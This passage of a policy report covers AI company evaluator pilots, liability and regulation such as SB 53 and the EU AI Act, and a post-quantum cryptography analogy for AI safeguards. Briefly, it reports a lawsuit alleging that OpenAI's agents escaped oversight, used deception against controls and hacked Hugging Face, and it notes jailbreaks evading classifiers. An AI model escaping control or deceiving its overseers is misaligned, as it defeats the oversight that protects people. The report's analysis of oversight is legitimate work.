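On 15 October, about five weeks after Amodei's pledge, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) adds that they have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company encourages employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports and can remove information only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

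OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. Besides METR and Apollo, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI models, and Goodfire, a company that examines their internal workings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements as pilots.

| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Limits on publication |
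|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Offices, laptops and internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk staff have | Anthropic can remove customer data, privileged legal material, details of model architecture and similar items |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | OpenAI can ask for confidential information to come out, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
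| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can ask for non-public information to come out; no results on models used only internally |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its access as scoped and treats the right to explain its own limitations as essential. Under a further condition quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo may publish something it learned from talking to OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. The condition protects OpenAI from careless remarks by its employees, but also discourages evaluators from relying on the people most likely to know about a problem.

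Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the individual staff and decides on requests for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, which removes one reason to please the company. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit, because ordinary outside testing misses those models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so someone with authority over the company will see them even if the public doesn't.

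Goodfire will act more like a contractor, helping to monitor and debug OpenAI's training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has a more ambitious first task, which is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own monitors missed. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed scope.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) concluded that the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive than the access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the programme, the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to start it voluntarily. He thinks it plausibly satisfies the White House Accord. If so, OpenAI can call the programme a success by the standard of that joint promise, which is lower than the one Altman set.

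These differences would matter less if the terms became more alike. Transluce plans to document its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators. Other evaluators could also use AEF-1 to compare what companies offer them. It could become the starting text for a consensus standard, though it isn't one itself.

### Can METR check Anthropic?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges doubts that METR's employees would meet the independence rules for financial auditors. These problems also weaken the comparison with banking, because a bank can't dismiss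 its regulator.

Anthropic's policy bars people from formally reviewing its Risk Reports if they have a financial interest in the company or if a family member, romantic partner or housemate works there. METR's published work also shows some independence. METR disagreed with Anthropic about the August threshold, a question that mattered to a company preparing to sell shares, and METR's researchers thought the public report understated the acceleration.

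Readers could not check much of METR's evidence, however. On 5 November it published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, not just information in the narrow categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

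Anthropic explained that the missing information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one, and the public cannot tell which mattered more. A British parliamentary committee asked for the full text. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He argued that a reason to keep something from rival companies was no reason to keep it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

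## How does the law treat developers that act early and those that wait?

A developer that bears only half of the harm it could prevent may wait when it ought to act. Negligence law can correct this by making people who take too little care pay for the injuries they cause. Courts decide how much care was enough, usually after an accident, and they can do so without a consensus standard.

### The tugs without radios

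In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost its last barge. The evening before, a weather station had broadcast a warning of strengthening winds, but neither tug received it because their owner had not supplied radios and the masters' own sets were out of order. The masters of four other tows had already taken shelter, partly because of an earlier, milder forecast.

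In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held tugs liable for lacking radios, even though only one company on their coast equipped its tugs with them. The barges' owner shared the loss because its barges were in poor condition. A radio cost little, was fairly reliable and warned crews of dangers they could learn about in no other way. Hand wrote that common practice can't be the final test, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind new devices, and that some precautions are so necessary that an owner must take them even if nobody else does. He didn't need to go that far to decide the case. Some tugs did have radios, so he could conclude that their owners were right "and the others too slack".

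Courts have applied the same reasoning to consensus standards. A federal appeals court wrote in 2013 that even formal industry standards don't settle whether a company was negligent. A developer that waited for a standard and then followed it exactly could still lose a negligence case, though it would start with an advantage because courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care. Another appeals court warned in 1996 against deciding without good reason that a whole trade is backward.

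A plaintiff would have a harder time winning a case over a missing outside audit of an AI model than over a missing radio, because experts still disagree about how to do these audits. The plaintiff would have a better chance if the developer had skipped something simple that several rivals already did, such as watching what AI agents do during a test.

Hand later expressed the test as a comparison in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A company should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of the accident times the harm. In the two-period example, the safeguard prevents 8 million of harm before the standard arrives, but Hand's test doesn't settle which cost to compare with that figure. A developer's lawyer would use the full cost of 10 million and call waiting reasonable. The plaintiff's lawyer would reply that the developer was going to buy a safeguard anyway, so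 acting early would have cost it only an expected 6 million.

The chance of losing in court can be enough to make a developer act early. Half of the 8 million falls on outsiders. If x is the chance that a court would make a developer that waited pay for that half, acting early is worth 4 + 4x million to the developer, which exceeds the expected cost of 6 million when x is above one half. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay out more than it owns.

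### Do early adopters create evidence against themselves?

Some lawyers worry more about the company that acts first. If it adopts a safeguard that others lack, plaintiffs may use the safeguard to show what was possible, and a court may then expect the company to keep using it.

The legal evidence mostly counts against companies that wait. Open Casebook's *24 B. Supplemental Chapters* reprints *Trimarco v. Klein*, a 1982 New York case in which a tenant was injured by the ordinary glass of a bathtub enclosure. A jury awarded him $240,000 after hearing that shatterproof glass was becoming the usual choice. The state's highest court ordered a new trial for another reason, but it accepted this kind of evidence, so other landlords' use of safer glass could help prove the case against a landlord who hadn't installed it.

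A company can also create evidence against itself by protecting one product and not another. In *Torre v. Harris Seybold Co* (1980), the Massachusetts Appeals Court let a jury consider a machine from 1976 when deciding whether a safer design had been feasible. US federal courts don't let plaintiffs use improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, because that would discourage repairs. But the rule doesn't cover improvements made before the injury, so it wouldn't protect a developer that was already monitoring its agents in one test environment but not in another.

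Starting a safeguard can also create a duty. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court said the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. A developer that offers to monitor customers' agents and then does it carelessly could be worse off than one that never offered.

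Audits also create records that can be used in lawsuits. When the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued OpenAI in June 2026, it accused the company of pressing ahead "despite knowing the danger of ChatGPT". An unresolved audit finding would be useful evidence for a claim like that, but a record showing that the company had fixed the problem would help its defence. Before hiring an auditor, a developer should therefore set aside money to fix what the audit finds.

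### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

US law punishes companies for deceptive promises, even voluntary ones. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes important claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers. Since the late 1990s, it has used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Most states have similar laws. A false statement about the present, such as "we monitor every test", is easier to challenge than a plan the company later changed.

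California is trying this approach against OpenAI, which it sued on 16 November 2026 over the agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the hack that its agents had escaped. The complaint cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

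Florida's suit against OpenAI has ten counts, including four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Private groups have also sued. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies as defendants, although Anthropic has a long record of publishing safety promises.

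### California's SB 53

Under deception law, a state has to show that a promise was likely to mislead somebody. California has removed that requirement for the largest developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. This applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had revenue above $500 million the year before. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

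| Duty | When |
|---|---|
| Review the framework | At least once a year |
| Publish any important change, with reasons | Within 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new frontier model | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from models used inside the company | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if it threatens death or serious injury |

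The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and incorporates national and international standards. The company doesn't have to adopt any particular standard, so the law works even while standards are missing. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

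California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Legislators cut the maximum from $10 million, according to an official analysis for the California State Assembly. They also narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, so a company could argue that it didn't have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which killed and injured nobody. The state would probably have to show that the models had used deception to get round the company's controls, and that this revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that an earlier federal draft didn't require actual harm.

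The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group thought OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI disputed. The two disagreed about what OpenAI's own framework meant, which becomes a legal question when the law requires a company to follow its framework.

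Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that California was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state laws. By early December no court had imposed a penalty under SB 53.

### Does enforcement discourage ambitious promises?

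A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write easier ones. Suppose one company promises to test its models every three months and another promises to test them "regularly". If the first is late with one test in ten, it breaks its promise an average of 0.4 times a year and could expect to pay up to $400,000 a year. The second will almost never break its promise. Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late in its policy's first year, which broke no law. A similar delay today could be a violation, though the penalty has to reflect its severity.

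The fines are small compared with the cost of a major safeguard. A company tempted to save $10 million by skipping one won't change its mind over a $1 million penalty. An investigation is probably a bigger deterrent, because the state can demand internal documents, and other plaintiffs may use whatever becomes public.

SB 53 also lets a developer withdraw a promise by changing its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law so punishes a company for breaking its own rules but adds little to S, the cost of replacing them. It seems to let a developer weaken a rule, release a model under the new version and explain the change a few weeks later.

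Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which separated its own plans from its advice to the industry, came less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing is weak evidence that enforcement makes companies more cautious, and Anthropic gave other reasons for the change. A company can also publish its boldest aims as goals instead of requirements, as Anthropic does in its roadmap, although a court might have to decide whether a particular goal was a promise.

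Legislators could discourage vague promises by setting a minimum that every company must meet. California mostly let companies decide what to promise, while the European Union went further toward setting such a minimum.

### Europe's two rewards

The EU's AI Act sets requirements in general terms and offers companies easier ways to prove that they meet them. The strongest is the presumption of conformity, which applies to companies that follow harmonised standards. European standards bodies write these standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission then lists them in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to show why. A company that uses another method has to argue that the method meets the Act's requirements.

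ISO/IEC 42001, though respected, gives no presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The European standards bodies have been drafting their own quality management standard because the Act's requirements are different. A company that adopted the ISO standard in 2024 will be able to reuse many of its procedures, but it can't rely on the certificate alone to show that it complies with the Act.

The Act lets developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission published the code in July 2025. In it, developers of the most powerful models promise to keep a safety framework, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

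Signing the code doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, but the Commission said it would focus on whether signatories were following it. The Commission may also count their commitments in their favour when setting fines. It promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Companies that refuse to sign must show by other means that they comply, and can expect more requests for information.

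Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Meta still has to obey the Act, but because it didn't sign, it can choose its own methods and has to defend them.

The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By early December it had not fined any developer under these powers, so it is not yet clear whether it will actually be more lenient with signatories.

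### The deadline that moved

The Act's rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants, show how developers can benefit from waiting. The Commission had asked European standards bodies to finish the supporting standards by April 2025. They missed the date, and the first draft reached public comment only that October. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, less than nine months before the main rules were due to apply. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed on fixed new dates.

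| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

A company that had prepared on time spent its money 16 months before it had to. If it paid 10 million and could have earned 10% a year on the money, the early spending cost it about 1.3 million. It also prepared without the finished standards, so it may have to pay again to fix whatever it guessed wrong. Rivals that did nothing kept their money and can read the standards before they prepare.

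The delay gave companies that had waited another advantage. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its rules start to apply, unless their makers later change the design significantly. Moving the date gave companies 16 more months to put systems on the market under that exemption.

Companies that prepared early still gave their customers safer systems in the meantime, and those that sell to banks or hospitals may win contracts by showing that they are ready. But companies that watched the deadline move will probably expect the next one to move too, and some will stop preparing. The EU could have reduced the incentive to wait by giving companies that prepared early some credit against later requirements.

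### Safe harbours in American states

Some American states reward companies for following a named framework before anyone requires it. This kind of safe harbour usually gives the company a defence in court, so it helps only after something has gone wrong.

Since 2018, Ohio has let a company sued over a data breach defend itself by showing that its security programme reasonably followed one of several named frameworks, including NIST's and the ISO 27000 series. When a framework's publisher revises it, the company has a year to conform to the new version. This is a sensible way to treat early adoption, because a company that chose a recognised practice in good faith doesn't lose its protection as soon as the practice changes.

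Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to companies that find their own violations through an internal review and substantially follow NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's 2024 AI law contained a similar defence that named NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. But Colorado postponed that law and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026, before the original took effect, so a company that had adopted a framework only for the legal protection would have gained nothing from it there.

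A safe harbour can make early action worthwhile for a company even when much of the benefit goes to others. A developer that would lose 2 million by acting early, because half the benefit goes to outsiders, would act if the legal defence were worth more than 2 million. But the defence applies only to companies that follow frameworks a state has named or recognised, so a company has less reason to try a better safeguard that isn't in any of them. NIST's AI guidance is also quite general, so a company might qualify for the defence through careful paperwork without making its models much safer.

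### May rivals agree to slow down?

A company that wants to act only alongside its rivals has to consider antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Companies can usually write safety standards together, because courts weigh the benefits against any harm to competition. An agreement to delay new models is riskier, since it looks more like an agreement to limit output.

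Good intentions alone do not excuse an agreement to limit competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger. A court could also reject that argument from AI companies that jointly paused training because competition was making them careless.

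Regulators also have reason to suspect joint safety programmes. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint research programme to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler, which had revealed the arrangement, paid nothing. In both cases officials objected to an alleged limit on how much companies would do, so a joint minimum that leaves every company free to do more is much easier to defend.

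A 2004 federal law limits the antitrust damages that many standards bodies face, but it doesn't protect the companies taking part. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had filled a standards meeting with new members to vote down plastic conduit, and the Supreme Court let the antitrust judgment against them stand. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would face less antitrust risk if the standards body they plan had open membership and fair votes.

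Companies can generally join in asking a government to impose a pause, because US law protects joint lobbying. Each can also slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November. Anthropic's published promises to match competitors' safeguards carry less legal risk than a private deal with them would, since Anthropic still decides for itself. A government could remove most of the remaining legal doubt by ordering the limits itself or by exempting narrowly defined safety agreements.

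### What the bills before Congress would change

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who would test models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
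| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Under the MONITOR Act, a developer that had never worked with outside evaluators could have its next release delayed while it learned how. That raises L, the value of what a company learns by acting early. The FRONTIER Act would do less to settle which safeguards are right, so a developer that waited for it might still not know which ones to build.

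The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would change incentives most directly. If developers had to pay for all the harm their models did to outsiders, a company that now gains 4 million from acting early would gain the full 8 million, which is more than the expected cost of 6 million. The company wouldn't need to guess which practice the government preferred. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's separate draft that would also make it easier for injured people to sue developers.

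Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three but think delay is its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. In the two-period example, acting and waiting are equally good when the wait is 18 months. Congress still has to pass the bill, so the actual wait would be longer, which favours acting now.

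A pending bill can also encourage delay by making companies less sure that their current practices will survive. If the prospect of a federal standard lowered p from 0.6 to 0.4, the developer in the two-period example would wait instead of acting. The bills have already changed quickly. The Office of Representative Jay Obernolte announced the original version in July, with sponsors from both parties, in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), but Obernolte, its Republican co-leader, isn't formally a sponsor of the revised version.

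AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as having enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. A developer that has built its procedures around these rules is now less likely to have to discard those procedures, because none of the three current federal bills would override stronger state laws. In July, Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged an earlier federal proposal harmful on balance because it would have overridden so many state AI laws.

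Early adopters are also trying to influence the law. Amodei has proposed a federal law covering risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself and the pace of frontier development, and says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following it voluntarily. But Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill the company circulated in October was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and would arguably have made it harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic's experience with evaluators makes its advice useful to Congress, but the company would also be subject to any law it helped write.

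## How can a developer act early and still change course?

A developer can limit the damage from a wrong guess by adopting a practice in a form that is easy to replace. Internet companies did this with new encryption methods, which they began trying in 2016, eight years before NIST published a standard. They gave up most of them.

### Data recorded now, decrypted later

When a browser connects to a website, the two computers agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be watching. This key exchange is secure only if an eavesdropper can't solve a certain mathematical problem. A large quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to solve some problems far faster than ordinary computers can, could break the methods in general use in 2016. Nobody had built one by then, and Braithwaite (2016) acknowledged in *Experimenting with Post-Quantum Cryptography* that one might never be built.

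Waiting was still risky, because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes a December notice in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. A company that changes its encryption later can't protect data that adversaries have already recorded.

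Preneel (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography (PQC)*, gives a formula for when an organisation should start changing its systems. If a capable quantum computer is Q years away, the change takes x years and the data must stay secret for y years, the organisation should start in Q − x − y years. With Q at 14, x at 4 and y at 10, it should start today. If the data must stay secret for 25 years, it should have started 15 years ago. For digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, y is close to zero because a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so work on signatures could wait ten years. Under the two-period rule, B was already large for long-lived secrets and still small for signatures.

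### Adding the new method to the old

Post-quantum methods rely on problems that quantum computers aren't known to solve quickly. In 2016 few people had tried to break these methods, so a company that simply switched to one might have exposed its users to attackers with ordinary computers.

Google used a hybrid instead. The browser and the server ran both an old key exchange and a new one, then derived the key from the two results. An attacker would have to break both exchanges to get the key. Braithwaite explained that users would be as safe as before if the new method failed, and would be protected even against a quantum computer if it held up.

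Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone will break the old method while the data still matters, and a 20% chance for the new one. If the two risks are independent, the chance that someone breaks both is 6%.

### Google's trials

In July 2016 Google turned on the hybrid for a small share of connections between a test version of Chrome and Google's servers. The new half was New Hope, a method Google said it did not want to make a "de-facto standard". Google said it would end the trial within two years, hopefully by replacing it with something better. Its engineers attached the same warning to the code, in Chromium's *TLS CECPQ1 (experimental post-quantum) ciphers*.

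Google ended the trial that November. According to ImperialViolet's *CECPQ1 results* (2016), a blog post by one of the engineers, the hybrid added one millisecond to the median connection, 20 to the slowest 5% and 150 to the slowest 1%. Nobody reported a fault. Google had also hoped the trial would get more cryptographers to attack methods of this type, but the engineer couldn't tell whether it had. New Hope worked, but Google removed it because the company wanted a "more multilateral approach" to anything permanent.

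By 2018 NIST was running an open competition, and the leading family of methods had so many candidates that there was "no obviously correct choice" (ImperialViolet, *CECPQ2*, 2018). In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, tested two methods for 53 days. HRSS was fast but had keys of about 1,100 bytes, while SIKE was slow but had keys of only about 330 bytes.

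In *The TLS Post-Quantum Experiment*, Kwiatkowski and Valenta compare two post-quantum key exchange methods, HRSS and SIKE, each used together with the old key exchange. They report that HRSS was faster for most users, but on the slowest 1% of Android connections, SIKE took about 3.3 to 3.6 seconds and HRSS took 4.1 to 4.5.

### The break of SIKE

Castryck and Decru (2023) note in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that SIKE advanced to the fourth round of NIST's competition on 5 July 2022. They had broken it within four weeks of that date. According to Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, their program defeated the version from the 2019 trial in less than an hour and the strongest version in about 20 hours. It also took under five minutes to solve a puzzle for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

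In 2019, Google and Cloudflare used SIKE alongside an older key exchange. If they had relied on SIKE alone, anyone who recorded those connections could have read them once SIKE was broken in 2022. xx network, whose messaging service also combined the two, told users in *Paper "An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH (preliminary version)"* (2022) that their messages were safe but that it would have to replace the post-quantum half.

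The hybrid limited the damage, but a future quantum computer could still decrypt those connections, which SIKE was meant to prevent. Users were no better protected against that threat than if the companies had waited.

### From the draft to the standard

NIST chose a method called Kyber in 2022 and spent two years turning it into a standard. By spring 2024, before the standard was final, Google had turned on a draft version for all desktop users of Chrome, again as half of a hybrid. According to Google's *Advancing Our Amazing Bet on Asymmetric Cryptography*, the rollout exposed old bugs in other companies' network equipment and gave the manufacturers time to fix them before the standard arrived.

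NIST meanwhile received more than 90 pages of comments on the draft, and on 13 August 2024 it published the final version, the *Module-Lattice-Based Key-Encapsulation Mechanism Standard* (2024), or ML-KEM. *Updates for FIPS 203* (Moody, 2024) summarises the changes from the draft, which were small but made ML-KEM incompatible with the version in Chrome.

Google therefore had to switch even though it had guessed right. It announced in *A new path for Kyber on the web* (2024) that Chrome would drop the draft version completely. Offering both versions would have meant sending too much data, and Google worried that other companies would come to depend on a temporary method. It gave website operators notice and suggested that they support both versions for a while.

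| Years | New half of the hybrid | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | New Hope | Google withdrew it after less than five months |
| 2018–19 | HRSS | NIST chose Kyber instead |
| 2019 | SIKE | Researchers broke it in 2022 |
| 2023–24 | Draft Kyber | NIST standardised it with small changes |

### What AI found in 2026

ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually alongside an older method (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*). On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an attack on the type of math problem ML-KEM is based on, which involves lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). An internal version of its model Claude found the attack, which needs a large quantum computer.

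The attack doesn't threaten ML-KEM in practice. A panel of cryptographers who saw the work in advance explained why in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Against the weakest version of ML-KEM, the attack would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations, vastly more than previously known attacks. Its advantage appears only as one part of the design grows, and ML-KEM keeps that part at a fixed size. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack, but doesn't know whether it will ever become more efficient than the older ones.

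The older half of the hybrid may be at greater risk. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Tsai quotes Cloudflare's chief executive advising people to assume the problem covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves. That would include Google's fallback in every trial, which was an elliptic-curve method.

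Google had kept the old method as a backup in case the new one failed, but the new one may now have to compensate for the old one's weaknesses. Websites that adopted the hybrid early are better prepared for a threat that few people expected in 2016. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their target for finishing the move of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

These discoveries also cast doubt on the 6% figure, which assumes that the two methods fail independently. If one AI model can find weaknesses in both, the chance that both will fail is higher. The review group recommends combining methods that use different mathematics and building systems in which each method can be replaced quickly.

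Mistakes in software are another reason to keep two methods. The ML-KEM standard itself was sound, but Das (2026), in *Incomplete Ciphertext Comparison in ML-KEM*, found that one widely available program checked only 1,536 of the 1,568 bytes it should have, which could let an attacker recover the key.

### Five rules for AI safeguards

The first rule is to keep the old practice when adding a new one. A developer could run a new classifier beside its existing one and block a request if either flags it. If the old classifier misses 20% of dangerous requests, the new one misses 30%, and their mistakes are independent, the pair will miss 6%. The real figure is probably higher, because a jailbreak that gets past one classifier will often get past another. False alarms also add up. If the two wrongly block 1% and 2% of harmless requests, together they could block nearly 3%. Adding outside audits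 has fewer side effects, as long as the developer doesn't cut its own tests to pay for them.

A temporary practice also needs an end date or a review date. When Google's trial ended, users went back to the protection they had before, which was acceptable because no quantum computer could yet break it. An end date suits an audit contract for one model, but a safeguard against something the current model can already do shouldn't lapse just because nobody renewed it. The company should set a review date for that safeguard and keep it until deciding what to do next. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could have a review date too.

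Publishing results lets other companies learn from a trial without repeating it. Google and Cloudflare published how slow each method was. A developer could publish how many attacks its classifier missed, how many harmless requests it blocked and how hard the testers tried. It may have to keep the successful attacks secret, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the methods behind their December discoveries. The review group asks AI companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent. This information would help defenders much more than attackers.

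Companies should also commit to an outcome before they commit to a method. Google used four methods toward one goal, keeping today's traffic secret from future quantum computers. An AI developer could promise that fewer than one in 1,000 skilled attempts to get help with a biological weapon will succeed, while remaining free to change how it blocks them. Testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to support that claim with 95% confidence. Even then, they would have tested only the attacks they could think of, and someone may find a new one years later, as Castryck and Decru did when they broke the idea behind SIKE after 11 years.

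Finally, the practice should be easy to replace. Browsers and servers identify each key exchange by a number, so they can add a new method without redesigning everything around it. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this agility as the real measure of readiness, ahead of faith in any one algorithm. An AI developer can replace a separate classifier fairly quickly, but changing a refusal trained into a model requires retraining and checking for side effects. The developer should therefore put the rules most likely to change in the classifier. It should also keep its old models and test results, so it can compare a new test with the one it replaces.

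### How hedging changes the threshold

Suppose half of the 10 million sunk cost in the two-period example pays for secure computers and record-keeping that any audit design would need. Suppose also that switching costs nothing extra, because the audit contract ends automatically and the developer has kept its existing tests. If standard-setters then endorse a different design, the developer loses only the other 5 million.

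The threshold then falls from 6 million to 0.4 × (5 + 0) = 2 million. A developer that captures only half of the 8 million benefit would lose 2 million by adopting fully but gain 2 million by adopting reversibly. It would therefore act without help from courts, customers or rivals.

| Chance that the standard endorses the practice | Threshold for full adoption | Threshold for reversible adoption |
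|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 0 | 15 | 5 |

The middle row uses the record of Google's trials, in which one of four methods became the standard. At those odds, full adoption isn't worthwhile even for society, which gains 8 million, while reversible adoption is barely worthwhile for a company that gains 4 million. For society, reversible adoption is worthwhile even if the standard is certain to endorse something else. A developer that can hedge this well has much less need to estimate p.

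However, a temporary audit may be shallower than a permanent one. If it prevents only half as much harm, society gains 4 − 2 = 2 million, the same as from full adoption. The company's share falls to 2 million, which just covers the expected cost. In this example, hedging is therefore worthwhile if it preserves more than half of the benefit.

### What flexibility costs

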